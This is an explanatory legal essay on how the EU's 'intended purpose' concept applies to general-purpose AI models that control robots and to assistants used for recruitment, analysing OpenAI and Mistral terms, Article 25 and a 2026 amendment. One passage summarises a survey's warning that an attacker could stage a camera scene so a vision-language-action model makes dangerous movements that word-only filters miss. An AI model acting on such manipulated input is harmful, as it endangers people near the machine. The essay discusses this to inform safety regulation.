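# Intended purpose in EU product law and general-purpose AI models that drive machines

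## What intended purpose means, and how a general-purpose model comes to move a machine

In European Union product law, the intended purpose of a product is the use its maker declares for it. A firm that sells chainsaws declares that they cut wood, and that declaration determines which dangers the firm has to study, which guards it has to fit and which warnings it has to print. The idea suits products that do one thing much better than it suits general-purpose AI models, the kind of software behind chat assistants. Such a model can write a letter, describe a photograph or plan a series of movements, and its supplier offers it for almost any such use. People now connect these models to robot arms, humanoid robots and home-built machines.

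Two EU laws are most relevant. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI systems and the models inside them. The 2023 Machinery Regulation covers machines, from bench saws to industrial robots, and will replace a 2006 directive in January 2027. A July 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission is to write equivalent rules into machinery law.

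### From a declared use to a CE mark

Both laws follow a pattern called the New Legislative Framework. Legislators set essential requirements in broad terms, and standards bodies and industry experts turn them into detailed technical standards (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*). If a maker follows such a standard, authorities start by assuming that the product complies, which is called a presumption of conformity. The standards are voluntary, and a maker can prove safety another way. The Commission wants to gather the framework into a single European Product Act, and a European Parliament paper (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the date for at least part of the proposals.

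The basic rule for machines, as EU-OSHA (the EU's agency for safety at work) summarises it, is that nobody may sell a machine or put it into service unless it meets the essential requirements when people install and maintain it properly and use it as intended, or under conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee. The other rules set out the procedure for meeting those requirements, which a bench saw can illustrate.

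Suppose the maker of a table saw writes in the manual that the saw is for cutting boards of dry wood up to 80 millimetres thick, and that one adult pushes the board through by hand. Before selling the saw, the maker has to carry out a risk assessment, following the steps in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The first step is to fix the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker then lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely an injury is, decides which risks need reducing, and reduces them. Annex I of the 2006 directive already included the first step in nearly the same words.

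The other steps in assessing a machine's risks depend on first establishing what the machine is for. If a saw is meant for cutting dry boards fed by hand, the maker can identify the main hazards: the operator's fingers may touch the blade, or the blade may catch the board and throw it back at the operator. If the same motor and table are sold for sawing frozen meat, the hazards change because the operator's hands are wet and the machine is hosed down every evening. Cutting steel produces sparks and hot chips. Nobody can estimate how likely or severe an injury would be without knowing what the saw will be used for.

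The Regulation also covers misuse, meaning use that the manual doesn't intend but that may follow from "readily predictable human behaviour". Some people will take the guard off to cut a groove, and others will saw round branches for firewood. The maker has to account for both in the design. It must first remove the hazard, then add guards and other protective measures, and only then warn about any remaining danger. A warning in the manual therefore can't replace a guard that the maker could have fitted. But the maker doesn't have to plan for someone who straps the saw to a pole to trim a hedge. One of the Regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) sets the same limit on enforcement, so a machine fails the requirements only under conditions that could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour.

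So a declaration narrows a maker's duties, though never below what people will predictably do with the thing.

The maker then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the saw meets the requirements. This involves compiling a technical file and following the procedure the law prescribes for that kind of machine. For many machines the maker may do this alone, but some riskier categories require a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities have approved for the job. Hand-fed circular saws are on a list of categories with special procedures, though even this depends on use, since the entry covers saws for wood, meat and similar materials but not saws for steel.

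If the saw passes, the maker signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, though buyers often take it for official approval. For many products, no public official has looked at anything before the mark goes on. State checks, called market surveillance, come afterwards. National authorities can demand the technical file, which the maker must keep for at least ten years. A maker who has reason to think the saw doesn't comply must fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and must alert the authorities if it endangers people.

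The authority needs the declared use here too, because an inspector who finds that the saw throws wet logs at its operator has to decide whether the maker intended the saw to cut wet logs or should have foreseen that use.

### Whose declaration counts

Machinery law defines intended use as use "in accordance with the information provided in the instructions for use", and the definition does not mention advertising. The AI Act considers more than the instructions. Article 3, as reproduced in AGORA's archive copy, *EU AI Act* (2024), defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Evidence of that purpose includes instructions and technical documentation, as well as "promotional or sales materials and statements".

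The difference could matter a lot for robots. For example, a manual might describe an arm for sorting parts inside a fence, while the company's promotional video shows the arm pouring tea for a child. The video is evidence of the arm's intended purpose under the AI Act but not under machinery law, although the company would then struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen this use.

The definitions of foreseeable misuse also differ. In the AI Act, it covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The reference to other systems has no counterpart in the machinery definition, and it fits software that other people connect to equipment its supplier has never seen.

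Both laws then place duties on whoever is responsible for the product. In the AI Act that is the provider, a person or body that "develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", or has somebody else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The term covers a bakery that runs an AI-controlled arm but not a family that uses one in its kitchen.

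In machinery law, the equivalent of the provider is the manufacturer, meaning anyone who makes a machine, or has one designed or made, and markets it under their own name. The definition also covers people who build a machine for their own use, with no exception for hobbies.

Neither law defines the integrator, although the integrator's work is often decisive in robotics. An integrator is a firm or person that buys an arm from one company, a gripper from another and access to a model from a third, and combines them into a working machine. In law an integrator has to fit one of the defined roles. The obvious candidate is manufacturer, because the Regulation defines machinery as linked parts "joined together for a specific application", and integrators do the joining. One company can also hold several roles at once. If it trains a model, builds the model into a robot and sells the robot under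 its own brand, it is the provider of the model, the provider of the AI system and the manufacturer of the machine.

### Why a model is not yet a system

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products by others, however the supplier brings it to market. The Commission also uses the amount of computing that went into training as a rough test. The supplier may deliver only a file of numbers to download, or a connection over which a customer's software sends text and gets text back.

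Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, general-purpose models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. Recitals don't bind courts, as Frohnapfel and colleagues point out, but this one has shaped how officials read the Act. In its published answers to frequent questions, the European Commission applies it to AI agents, programs that take in information and then act on it. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some interface, so the Commission treats it as an AI system. A general-purpose AI system is one that keeps the model's wide range of uses, such as a chat assistant that can draft a contract or explain a rash.

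The distinction between models and systems matters because the definition of intended purpose is about AI *systems*. A provider declares what a system is for. The definition doesn't require a declared use for a model, and it would be odd if it did, since a general-purpose model is general-purpose because it is good for many things. Suppliers of these models have their own duties, which, unlike the saw maker's, don't start from a declared use.

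The definition of an AI system covers systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", so it can include one that moves a robot arm.

### Three ways from a model to a motor

A model produces strings of symbols. To move anything, a symbol has to reach an actuator, a part such as a motor or valve that turns a signal into movement or force. The three main ways of connecting a model to an actuator differ in how much lies between the two. The example used for all three is a robotic arm on a workbench that has to move cups from a tray to a shelf.

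In one arrangement, the model writes code and a person runs it. A technician types a request, and the model returns a program. The technician reads the program, perhaps tries it in a simulator, and loads it onto the robot's controller, the computer that works out how each joint must turn. The controller applies whatever speed and force limits it has and sends targets to the drives, electronic units that feed current to the motors. A person can therefore check the model's output before it moves anything. The program also stays the same from one day to the next, so the technician can test it as they would test a colleague's. How well this protects against errors depends on the person, and someone who can't read code and just presses "run" adds very little.

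Function calls let a model move a machine without anyone having to see or relay its output first. A programmer gives the model a list of named functions with a short description of each. When a user says "put the cups away", the model produces a line that names a function and fills in values such as a position and a grip strength. Ordinary software, usually written by the integrator, reads the line and passes the command to the arm's controller. The model then receives the result and picks the next call. Only the function list, any checks in the integrator's software, and the controller come between the model and the arm. The European Commission gives "issuing function calls" as its example of how an AI agent acts on its surroundings.

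Much then depends on which functions the programmer put on the menu. A function that means "place a cup on shelf three" limits the model to handling cups and shelves, and an integrator who offers only functions like this has come close to declaring a purpose, in code if not in a manual. Functions that mean "move the hand to this point" and "close the gripper" let the model do anything the arm can physically do, including pick up a knife, so they don't indicate any purpose.

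The model often runs in a data centre far from the arm, and some of the Machinery Regulation's requirements are directly relevant to this. The manufacturer must design the machine so that connecting another device to it, even a remote one, losing a network connection, or an error in the control system's logic doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. These rules place the burden of preventing hazards on the control layer between the model and the motor. That seems right, because the manufacturer can usually test a controller far more thoroughly than a model.

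The remaining and most direct way is to use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks of AI in physical machines, describes such models as treating control as "next-token prediction". A chat model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. A vision-language-action model predicts the next piece of movement in much the same way, perhaps a shift of the hand by a few millimetres. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second.

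The machine has no program that a technician can read beforehand and no list of permitted actions. The model's output passes through a low-level controller, which turns target positions into motor currents, and through whatever limits on speed, force and reach its maker has built in. An emergency stop also works, but only if somebody is near enough to press it.

Those limits catch only some dangers. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The glass would end up on the floor even if every movement were slow, gentle and within reach. They also warn that an attacker could arrange a scene in front of the camera so that the model produces dangerous movements, and that defences which check only images or only words might not catch this. The paper reviews other people's results and includes no robot trials of its own, so it can't establish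 how often such things happen. But it explains why filtering the user's words is a weak safeguard for a machine that also acts on camera images.

Designers can mix the three. A general-purpose model may break "tidy the kitchen" into steps and issue a function call for each, while a vision-language-action model controls the grasping. The more that models handle between the instruction and the movement, the less a person has written down in advance about what the machine will do.

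### Anything, programmable, and a spoken request

Go back to the first step of the saw maker's risk assessment, fixing the limits of the machine, and try it on the arm.

The model supplier can't say what the machine is for, because it offers a model for a wide range of tasks, and the definition of intended purpose doesn't cover models anyway. The robot maker sells an arm that customers can program. Without a tool or a task, the arm may not legally be a machine. The Regulation has a separate category, partly completed machinery, for an assembly that "cannot in itself perform a specific application" and that its maker intends only for building into something else. Whoever completes the machine, who might be an integrator, then has to state its application, but might describe it as broadly as "general assistance in the home".

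The arm first gets a definite use when the user speaks to it, and that use can change from day to day: "put the cups away" on Monday, "slice the bread" on Tuesday, "hold this ladder for me" on Wednesday. But a spoken request isn't a manual or a sales brochure, and somebody talking to a robot in their own kitchen is neither a provider nor a manufacturer, and may not even be a deployer. The user therefore decides what the machine is for just before it moves, but has no part in the procedure that was supposed to start from that decision.

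Commentators saw the difficulty early, at least for software. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the news service MLex, wrote in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* that the notion "doesn't sit quite right" with general-purpose systems, and asked what the intended purpose of a system with infinite uses could be. The question is more pressing for hardware. Under the Machinery Regulation, the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space". Lawyers can argue about whether a model that stops learning after training counts as self-evolving. If it does, an engineer can define the movement space with a fence or a few lines of code, but the task is harder to define.

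Foreseeable misuse doesn't fill the gap either. The saw's maker could list the few mistakes people would predictably make, but people will predictably ask an arm that takes spoken requests for anything they would ask a person to do by hand. A risk assessment that covered all of those requests would never end, and one that covered only the uses mentioned in the documents would miss most of what the arm does in a week. If the model supplier says "anything", the robot maker says "programmable" and the user says "slice the bread", it is unclear which of them, if any, has declared a purpose.

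## An assistant sold for any use, with dangerous uses excluded in its terms

Whether anyone has declared a purpose is easier to test first in an example that involves only software, not a machine. Suppose a staffing agency pays for a general-purpose AI system, an assistant that its supplier advertises for almost any office work. The supplier's terms exclude some dangerous uses. The agency pastes in 300 applications for warehouse jobs, asks the assistant to score them, and invites the twenty highest scorers to an interview.

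Scoring job applicants is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Annex III of the Act (unrelated to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation) lists such uses, including recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. With some exceptions, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the list. A system can also be classed as high-risk through product law, and this route matters more for machines.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, take it through a conformity assessment and register it. A deployer mostly has to follow the provider's instructions and have competent people supervise the system. The agency would prefer to be a deployer. If the supplier intended the assistant for recruitment, the agency is only a deployer. If not, the agency may have made itself the provider.

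### Broad sales pitches and bare disclaimers

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, gives the most direct official answer so far. It covers systems with several purposes, including general-purpose ones. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the manual, the technical file and the advertising, and the paragraph adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies.

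If those documents present a system as "broadly applicable" and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms isn't enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Any limits must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

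So a supplier can't market its assistant to recruiters on its website and then rely on a clause deep in its terms to exclude recruitment from the intended purpose. The international law firm DLA Piper (2026) comments that this "may set a high bar", since many suppliers mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

The guidelines don't bind anyone, as the European Commission acknowledges in the draft, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. They will still carry weight. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, describes them as the supervising authorities' starting point for interpreting the Act. It also reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. By early December there was no sign of that version,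 or of the separate guidelines on Article 25 that the Commission is preparing. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act didn't change the definition of intended purpose, so the wording on which paragraph 12 is based is still in force.

### OpenAI's sales pages and usage policy

OpenAI, the company behind the ChatGPT assistant, publishes enough about its products to try the test on.

OpenAI's general descriptions of its assistant are very broad. Its *ChatGPT capabilities overview*, a help page, describes an assistant that "can help with a wide variety of tasks". OpenAI's *ChatGPT fundamentals* (2025) has almost the same phrase, and an older copy of OpenAI's training material gave beginners a ready-made prompt with a blank for their job title. On its business page, OpenAI offers models for "the work your teams do every day" and advertises events on legal work and on redesigning banking workflows.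 None of this mentions a high-risk use by name, but leaving the job title blank does little to limit the uses on offer.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for HR* (2025), last updated in May 2026, comes much closer to the staffing agency. One sentence reads "ChatGPT guides recruiting processes, engagement planning, and employee communication." The sample prompts below it are more modest requests for interview questions and a job description. The page also has a prompt for comparing other companies' candidate-screening tools, but none for scoring or rejecting applicants. OpenAI's lawyers could fairly argue that drafting questions for a human interviewer isn't the same as choosing whom to hire. But the page doesn't tell HR teams to keep the assistant away from that choice, and "guides recruiting processes" would lead most readers to think it can help.

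Any limits must therefore come from the terms. The key sentence in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas listed under it overlap heavily with those in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, insurance and migration. The list also includes "product safety components", a phrase that belongs to the Act's product-law route.

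The policy excludes this use only "without human review", so if a recruiter at the agency reads the scores before sending out invitations, the agency has arguably complied. The AI Act has no such exception. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having a person check the results can't take a system out of that category. The Act does exempt some listed uses that pose little risk, such as narrow preparatory tasks, but never where the system profiles people. Scoring applicants on their histories and abilities almost certainly counts as profiling.

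OpenAI recently changed this sentence. In OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), it covered high-stakes "decisions". The current version covers "actions", including decisions, transactions and submissions, and keeps the exception for human review. The new wording suits agents that carry out tasks as well as give advice.

A stricter sentence in OpenAI's policy forbids customers to rate or sort people by their social behavior, character or biometric data, and gives profiling as an example. It makes no exception for human review. Taken literally, it might forbid the agency's scoring altogether, but then it is hard to see why the policy also lists employment among the areas where a customer may automate high-stakes actions with a human checking them. A customer who reads both sentences can't tell whether OpenAI forbids scoring applicants or allows it under supervision, although the limits are supposed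 to be clear, concrete and coherent.

The policy's strictest bans cover uses such as real-time biometric identification in public spaces and predicting crime from someone's personality. These bans closely follow the AI Act's outright prohibitions, so they do little to separate ordinary uses from high-risk ones. A rule on professional advice is also conditional, allowing tools that give "tailored advice that requires a license" if a licensed professional is suitably involved. OpenAI does restrict one high-risk area, law enforcement, by requiring its own review and approval before anyone uses its services for that purpose.

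OpenAI may also grant chosen partners exceptions to its rules, sometimes with written terms. Such an exception would itself be good evidence that OpenAI intended the partner's use. The opening reminder that the rules are "no substitute for legal requirements" excludes no uses and leaves the customer to work out the law.

Under the draft's wording, recruitment looks like part of ChatGPT's intended purpose, which would make OpenAI the provider of a high-risk system. The case is weaker for migration decisions because the pages described here don't promote that use, although presenting ChatGPT so broadly might be enough by itself. OpenAI isn't breaking any rule at present, because the duties for Annex III systems only start on 2 December 2027, and it could rewrite the few sentences at issue before then.

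The *Additional Terms* (2025) of Mistral AI, a French model supplier, state that the company "does not provide any High-Risk AI Systems under the Agreement" and that it isn't the provider of any product a customer builds with its models. Both statements describe Mistral's legal position without telling customers what not to do, so under paragraph 12 they would count for little if Mistral's marketing contradicted them. Mistral's *Usage Policy* has more useful wording, since a customer can tell what it covers. It lists running energy, transport and water infrastructure among activities with a high risk of physical harm.

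### How a customer becomes the provider

If a supplier does manage to keep high-risk uses out of its intended purpose, Article 25 determines what happens to a customer who goes ahead anyway. In the amended text, which the Commission's help desk for the Act publishes as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, there are three ways for a customer, importer, distributor or other third party to become the provider of a high-risk system:

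- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the parties can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so that the system becomes high-risk. The text expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

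The staffing agency would come under the last of these, Article 25(1)(c). The original supplier would then no longer be the provider "of that specific AI system", meaning the assistant as the agency uses it, but would remain the provider of the assistant it sells to everyone else.

The agency now has to assess a system whose inner workings it has never seen, so the Act requires the first provider to cooperate closely and supply the necessary information and technical access. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, made this duty much more specific. Where relevant, the first provider must now hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing and validation. The agency might learn, for example, that the assistant scores people lower when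 their work history has gaps, and be able to run a thousand invented applications through it to check. The first provider can still protect its trade secrets.

None of this applies if the first provider "has clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exemption covers the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role, so a supplier that forbids conversion would still be a provider of the converted system. A court would probably limit the exemption to the duty to cooperate and hand over documents, because the rest of the exemption mentions only that duty and legislators can hardly have wanted to punish the more careful supplier.

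Mistral doesn't seem to rely on this exemption. In its terms, it promises "reasonable information" for the conformity assessment of a customer who has "repurposed" a Mistral system into a high-risk one. This is more generous than a flat ban, but the terms date from November 2025 and don't include a promise of access for testing, which the amended article explicitly lists.

Article 25(4) may give the agency another way to get help. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool or service that goes into it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The amendment extended this requirement to cover AI models. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if they give their models away. The exemption for a supplier that has ruled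 out high-risk conversion appears only in Article 25(2), so the agency could apparently still demand an agreement from a supplier whose terms forbid the agency's use. In practice, the supplier would more likely close the account than agree.

Once Article 25 applies, failing to share information under Article 25(2) or to make the agreement under Article 25(4) can also lead to a fine. In July the European Union added both duties to Article 99(4) of the AI Act, which caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and now also for the somewhat larger small mid-caps, the cap is the lower of the two figures. The rejected applicants don't receive any of this money and would have to bring their own claims, for example under discrimination law, most obviously against the agency that turned them down.

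Article 25 starts to apply at the same time as the other high-risk duties, which is December 2027 for recruitment. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption may not last long for an assistant whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months.

### Did the customer change the purpose, or only use what it bought?

Article 25(1)(c) moves the provider's role to the customer only if the system wasn't already high-risk. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, an assistant advertised in broad terms is high-risk from the start. Its seller therefore remains the provider. The agency hasn't changed the assistant's purpose, because it has used it for one of the things the seller is taken to have offered.

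| How the supplier presents the assistant | Provider for the agency's scoring | Must the supplier share documents under Article 25(2)? |
|---|---|---|
| For almost anything, without consistent limits | The supplier | No, because it has to do the assessment itself |
| For ordinary office work, with recruitment excluded everywhere but no ban on converting the system | The agency | Yes |
| The same, with a clear ban on converting it into a high-risk system | The agency | No |

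The bottom row is the worst for the agency, which has all of the duties and the weakest claim to assistance. The draft also encourages suppliers to aim for this row, because a supplier that writes one clear ban and repeats it in every brochure avoids both the provider's role and the duty to cooperate. That may be fair to a customer who read the ban and ignored it, but a small agency that never opened the terms would find it harsh.

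But this all depends on paragraph 12 being right, and there is a reasonable argument that the customer sets the purpose, at least for general-purpose systems. Article 25(1)(c) mentions those systems by name, and almost all of them are sold for a very wide range of work. If broad marketing alone made them high-risk, the clause would apply only to the few whose suppliers had consistently excluded every high-risk use, and legislators seem unlikely to have named general-purpose systems just for those few. The customer also knows things the supplier can't, such as which jobs are open, who applies and what the agency does with a low score. If the customer didn't set the purpose, the supplier would have to assess the same assistant for hiring, lending, exam marking and everything else on the list.

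The July amendment also supports this view. It banned AI systems intended to create sexual images of people without their consent, as well as systems for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lack adequate safeguards. Legislators thus explicitly made providers answerable for uses they didn't intend, but made no comparable change for Annex III uses. Paragraph 12 nevertheless refers to what is feasible and foreseeable in determining what a supplier *intended*. Two paragraphs earlier, the draft distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is by definition outside that purpose. The Commission could reply that foreseeability only strengthens a conclusion already drawn from the sales material, but paragraph 12 doesn't make that clear.

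The argument for looking at the seller's presentation starts from the definition of intended purpose, which refers to the provider's intention, counts advertising as evidence and doesn't mention the buyer's intention. If a company tells HR departments that its assistant guides recruiting, and an HR department then uses it for recruiting, it is hard to say that the HR department modified the purpose. There is also a practical reason, which is that disclaimers are easy to write. If they took effect regardless of the marketing, every supplier would include one, and thousands of customers with no access to the model would have to do the conformity assessments.

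I̶t is also unclear what "classified" means in Article 25(1)(c).

The European Commission leaves the initial classification to the provider, with authorities supervising. Suppose a supplier wrongly decides that its assistant isn't high-risk. If "classified" refers to that decision, the condition is met and the role of provider can still pass to the agency, so the supplier benefits from its own mistake. If it refers to the correct classification, the supplier keeps the role. The second reading seems better, because otherwise paragraph 12 would have little effect on a supplier that ignored it.

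Misusing a system is also different from changing its purpose. If the supplier has properly excluded recruitment in every document, an employee of the agency who pastes applications into a chat window one afternoon is using the assistant outside its intended purpose, which sounds like misuse. If the agency writes permanent scoring instructions, connects the assistant to its applicant database and names the result in its staff manual, it has given the system a new purpose in a much fuller sense. The Act doesn't specify when misuse becomes a change of purpose. The promised guidelines on Article 25 are the natural place to settle this.

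The definition of intended purpose favours the supplier's presentation of the product where the supplier has promoted the disputed use, as with recruitment.

The argument for the customer is stronger when the supplier's materials are general and the customer has built something specific, such as a tool for assessing asylum claims.

Who counts as the provider also affects who investigates. Under the July amendment, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If OpenAI is the provider of the recruitment use, the AI Office would supervise it and could fine it. If the agency has become the provider, the case would probably go to a national authority, since the agency didn't develop the model.

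### The same terms applied to a robot arm

OpenAI's policy does not address robots. If a bakery lets the assistant issue function calls to an arm that slices bread, the closest rule is again the one on high-stakes actions, which OpenAI defines to include steps that materially affect a person's safety. Nobody reviews each cut before the blade moves, and it is unclear from the policy whether a baker standing next to the emergency stop would count as human review.

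A disclaimer also protects a supplier less here than in recruitment. For AI built into a regulated product, the European Commission considers the declared purpose and, separately, whether a failure of the system would endanger people. A supplier can choose how it describes the purpose, but the description doesn't change whether a failing bread slicer could injure someone.

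## The 2026 amendment that took machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk rules

Under the original AI Act, the maker of an AI-controlled bread slicer could have had to follow both machinery law and the rules for high-risk AI systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment, ended most of that overlap. An AI system in a machine can still count as high-risk, but the AI Act itself then requires almost nothing of the machine's maker. The high-risk requirements are supposed to apply again through machinery law by August 2028.

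### From Section A to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. For products under the laws in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply on top of the product law. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the AI Act leaves nearly everything to the product law. The 2026 amendment deleted machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

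The practical effect comes from Article 2(2), which names the only parts of the AI Act that apply to a high-risk AI system in a Section B product:

- Article 6(1), the test for whether the system is high-risk at all.
- Article 60a, a new article on testing in real-world conditions.
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws and also deal with systems already on the market and with reviews of the Act.

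None of these requires a robot maker to design, document or monitor anything in a particular way. The high-risk rules on training data, human oversight and incident reporting won't apply directly.

The rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are trial schemes supervised by an authority, apply only once machinery law has taken over the AI Act's requirements. Article 60a may help sooner, because it lets member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products outside a sandbox. The state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the maker must then agree a testing plan with the authority. A company can therefore use Article 60a to test a humanoid in a working warehouse only if the country where the warehouse is has chosen to take part.

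Machines also fall outside the AI Office's exclusive powers. If a model supplier built a robot around its own model, the AI Office would supervise the model, but national authorities would supervise the AI system in the robot.

### What the Commission must write into machinery law

The amendment also changed the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Regulation's Annex III, which already sets out how manufacturers must design and build safe machines. It will do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Parliament and the Council have empowered it to write. Either institution can block a delegated act within two months, or within four if one of them asks for more time.

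The new requirements have to reflect the relevant parts of these AI Act provisions:

| AI Act provision | Subject |
|---|---|
| Chapter III, Section 2 | Risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity |
| Article 17 | Quality management |
| Article 19 | Keeping the logs |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents |

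The word "relevant" gives the Commission some discretion. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), an internal note from April, says that a safety component in a machine might not meaningfully affect most fundamental rights. The Commission could reasonably drop some checks on that ground. But it must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and the delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

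The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so for about eighteen months makers may have to work with its existing requirements alone. Makers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act until machinery law has its own, and a system that follows them is presumed to conform to the requirements of Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". The Commission has yet to write those requirements, so the presumption has little effect for now.

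In the meantime, makers still have a general duty to assess risks. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise them to base the assessment on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology, because of the liability risk. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows workplace safety rules, concludes that the reform's effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

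### The written agreement that machine builders won't get

The Commission does not have to copy Article 25 of the AI Act, which requires a provider and its model supplier to make a written agreement.

On the wording, a machine builder therefore loses the right to such an agreement, because Article 2(2) leaves out Article 25 for high-risk AI in machinery. The agreement exists to help the provider comply with the AI Act, and a machine builder no longer has high-risk duties under the Act. This also answers the possible objection that Article 2(2) limits the rules for AI systems, while Article 25(4) also binds the model supplier. It is perhaps more accurate to say that builders will never get the right, because Article 25 hadn't yet started to apply to AI in products.

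The Commission could hardly use a delegated act to restore a software company's duty to sign an agreement. It has power to add health and safety requirements to an annex that governs how manufacturers design and build machines, and that duty doesn't fit there. The Commission could instead forbid builders to use a model they know too little about. That might protect the public, but it would bind only the builder, and the supplier could still refuse to sign an agreement.

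Several of the provisions that the Commission must copy call for information that only the model's supplier has. A builder may have to document how someone else trained a model, or show how accurate and robust it is, without a legal right under Article 25 to the information needed. A large robot manufacturer can negotiate for that information, but a five-person integrator that connects to a model on standard terms probably can't.

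Suppliers of general-purpose AI models must still give documentation to companies that build those models into AI systems. Article 2(2) doesn't affect this duty because the duty concerns models. The documentation covers what the model can do, its limits and how to integrate it, but not the tailored help or testing access that a builder could seek in an Article 25 agreement. Anything beyond the documentation depends on the builder's contract with the supplier.

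Article 25 might also apply if a machine's AI system has a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act. For example, a warehouse robot's AI system that also allocates tasks to human staff according to their behaviour has a high-risk use under that annex. Article 2(2) restricts the Act only for systems that are high-risk through product law. The amendment has a rule on which conformity assessment to follow when an Annex III use overlaps with a Section A product, but no such rule for Section B. The builder could reasonably argue that Article 25 applies in full to that system, though no court has considered the argument.

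Hardly anyone seems to have discussed the loss of Article 25. Lawyers at Covington, in a post on LexBlog, describe both machinery's removal from the high-risk rules and the stronger Article 25 without connecting them. The short position paper from VDMA, the German machine builders' association, doesn't mention Article 25, although its members may be the ones hurt by the loss. For toy makers, the article still applies to high-risk AI unless the Commission finds that toy law already provides equivalent protection.

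### Declared purpose or dangerous failure

Because Article 6(1) still applies, a machine builder has to work out whether an AI system is high-risk. That classification now determines whether the future requirements in machinery law will apply. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is either a safety component or itself a product under machinery law, and only if that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

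Under the amended Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it meets either a purpose test or a failure test. It meets the purpose test if it fulfils a safety function, and the amendment added that it does so only if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. Recital 7 confirms that the provider determines that purpose. A component meets the failure test if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever the provider calls it.

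New paragraphs in Article 6 repeat the distinction. Article 6(1a) excludes systems "solely used" for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Council's negotiators had wanted all the conditions in Article 3(14) "to avoid any double reading", and the Parliament had wanted to change Article 6; the final text changes both articles.

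In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission compares the two tests in a table. The provider has a high degree of control over the purpose test, where the evidence is in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. It has less control over the failure test, where the evidence is in the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. The draft's examples show how this works:

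| AI system | Declared purpose | Result of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops or slows a robot when someone enters its cell | Preventing injury | The robot may hit the person | Yes, by declared purpose |
| Control of lift doors | Efficient operation | The doors may injure a passenger | Yes, by failure |
| Control of a household gas burner | Saving energy | Carbon monoxide, fire or explosion, if the design allows it | Yes, by failure |
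| Heating schedule that adapts to the household | Saving energy | Discomfort or higher bills | No |

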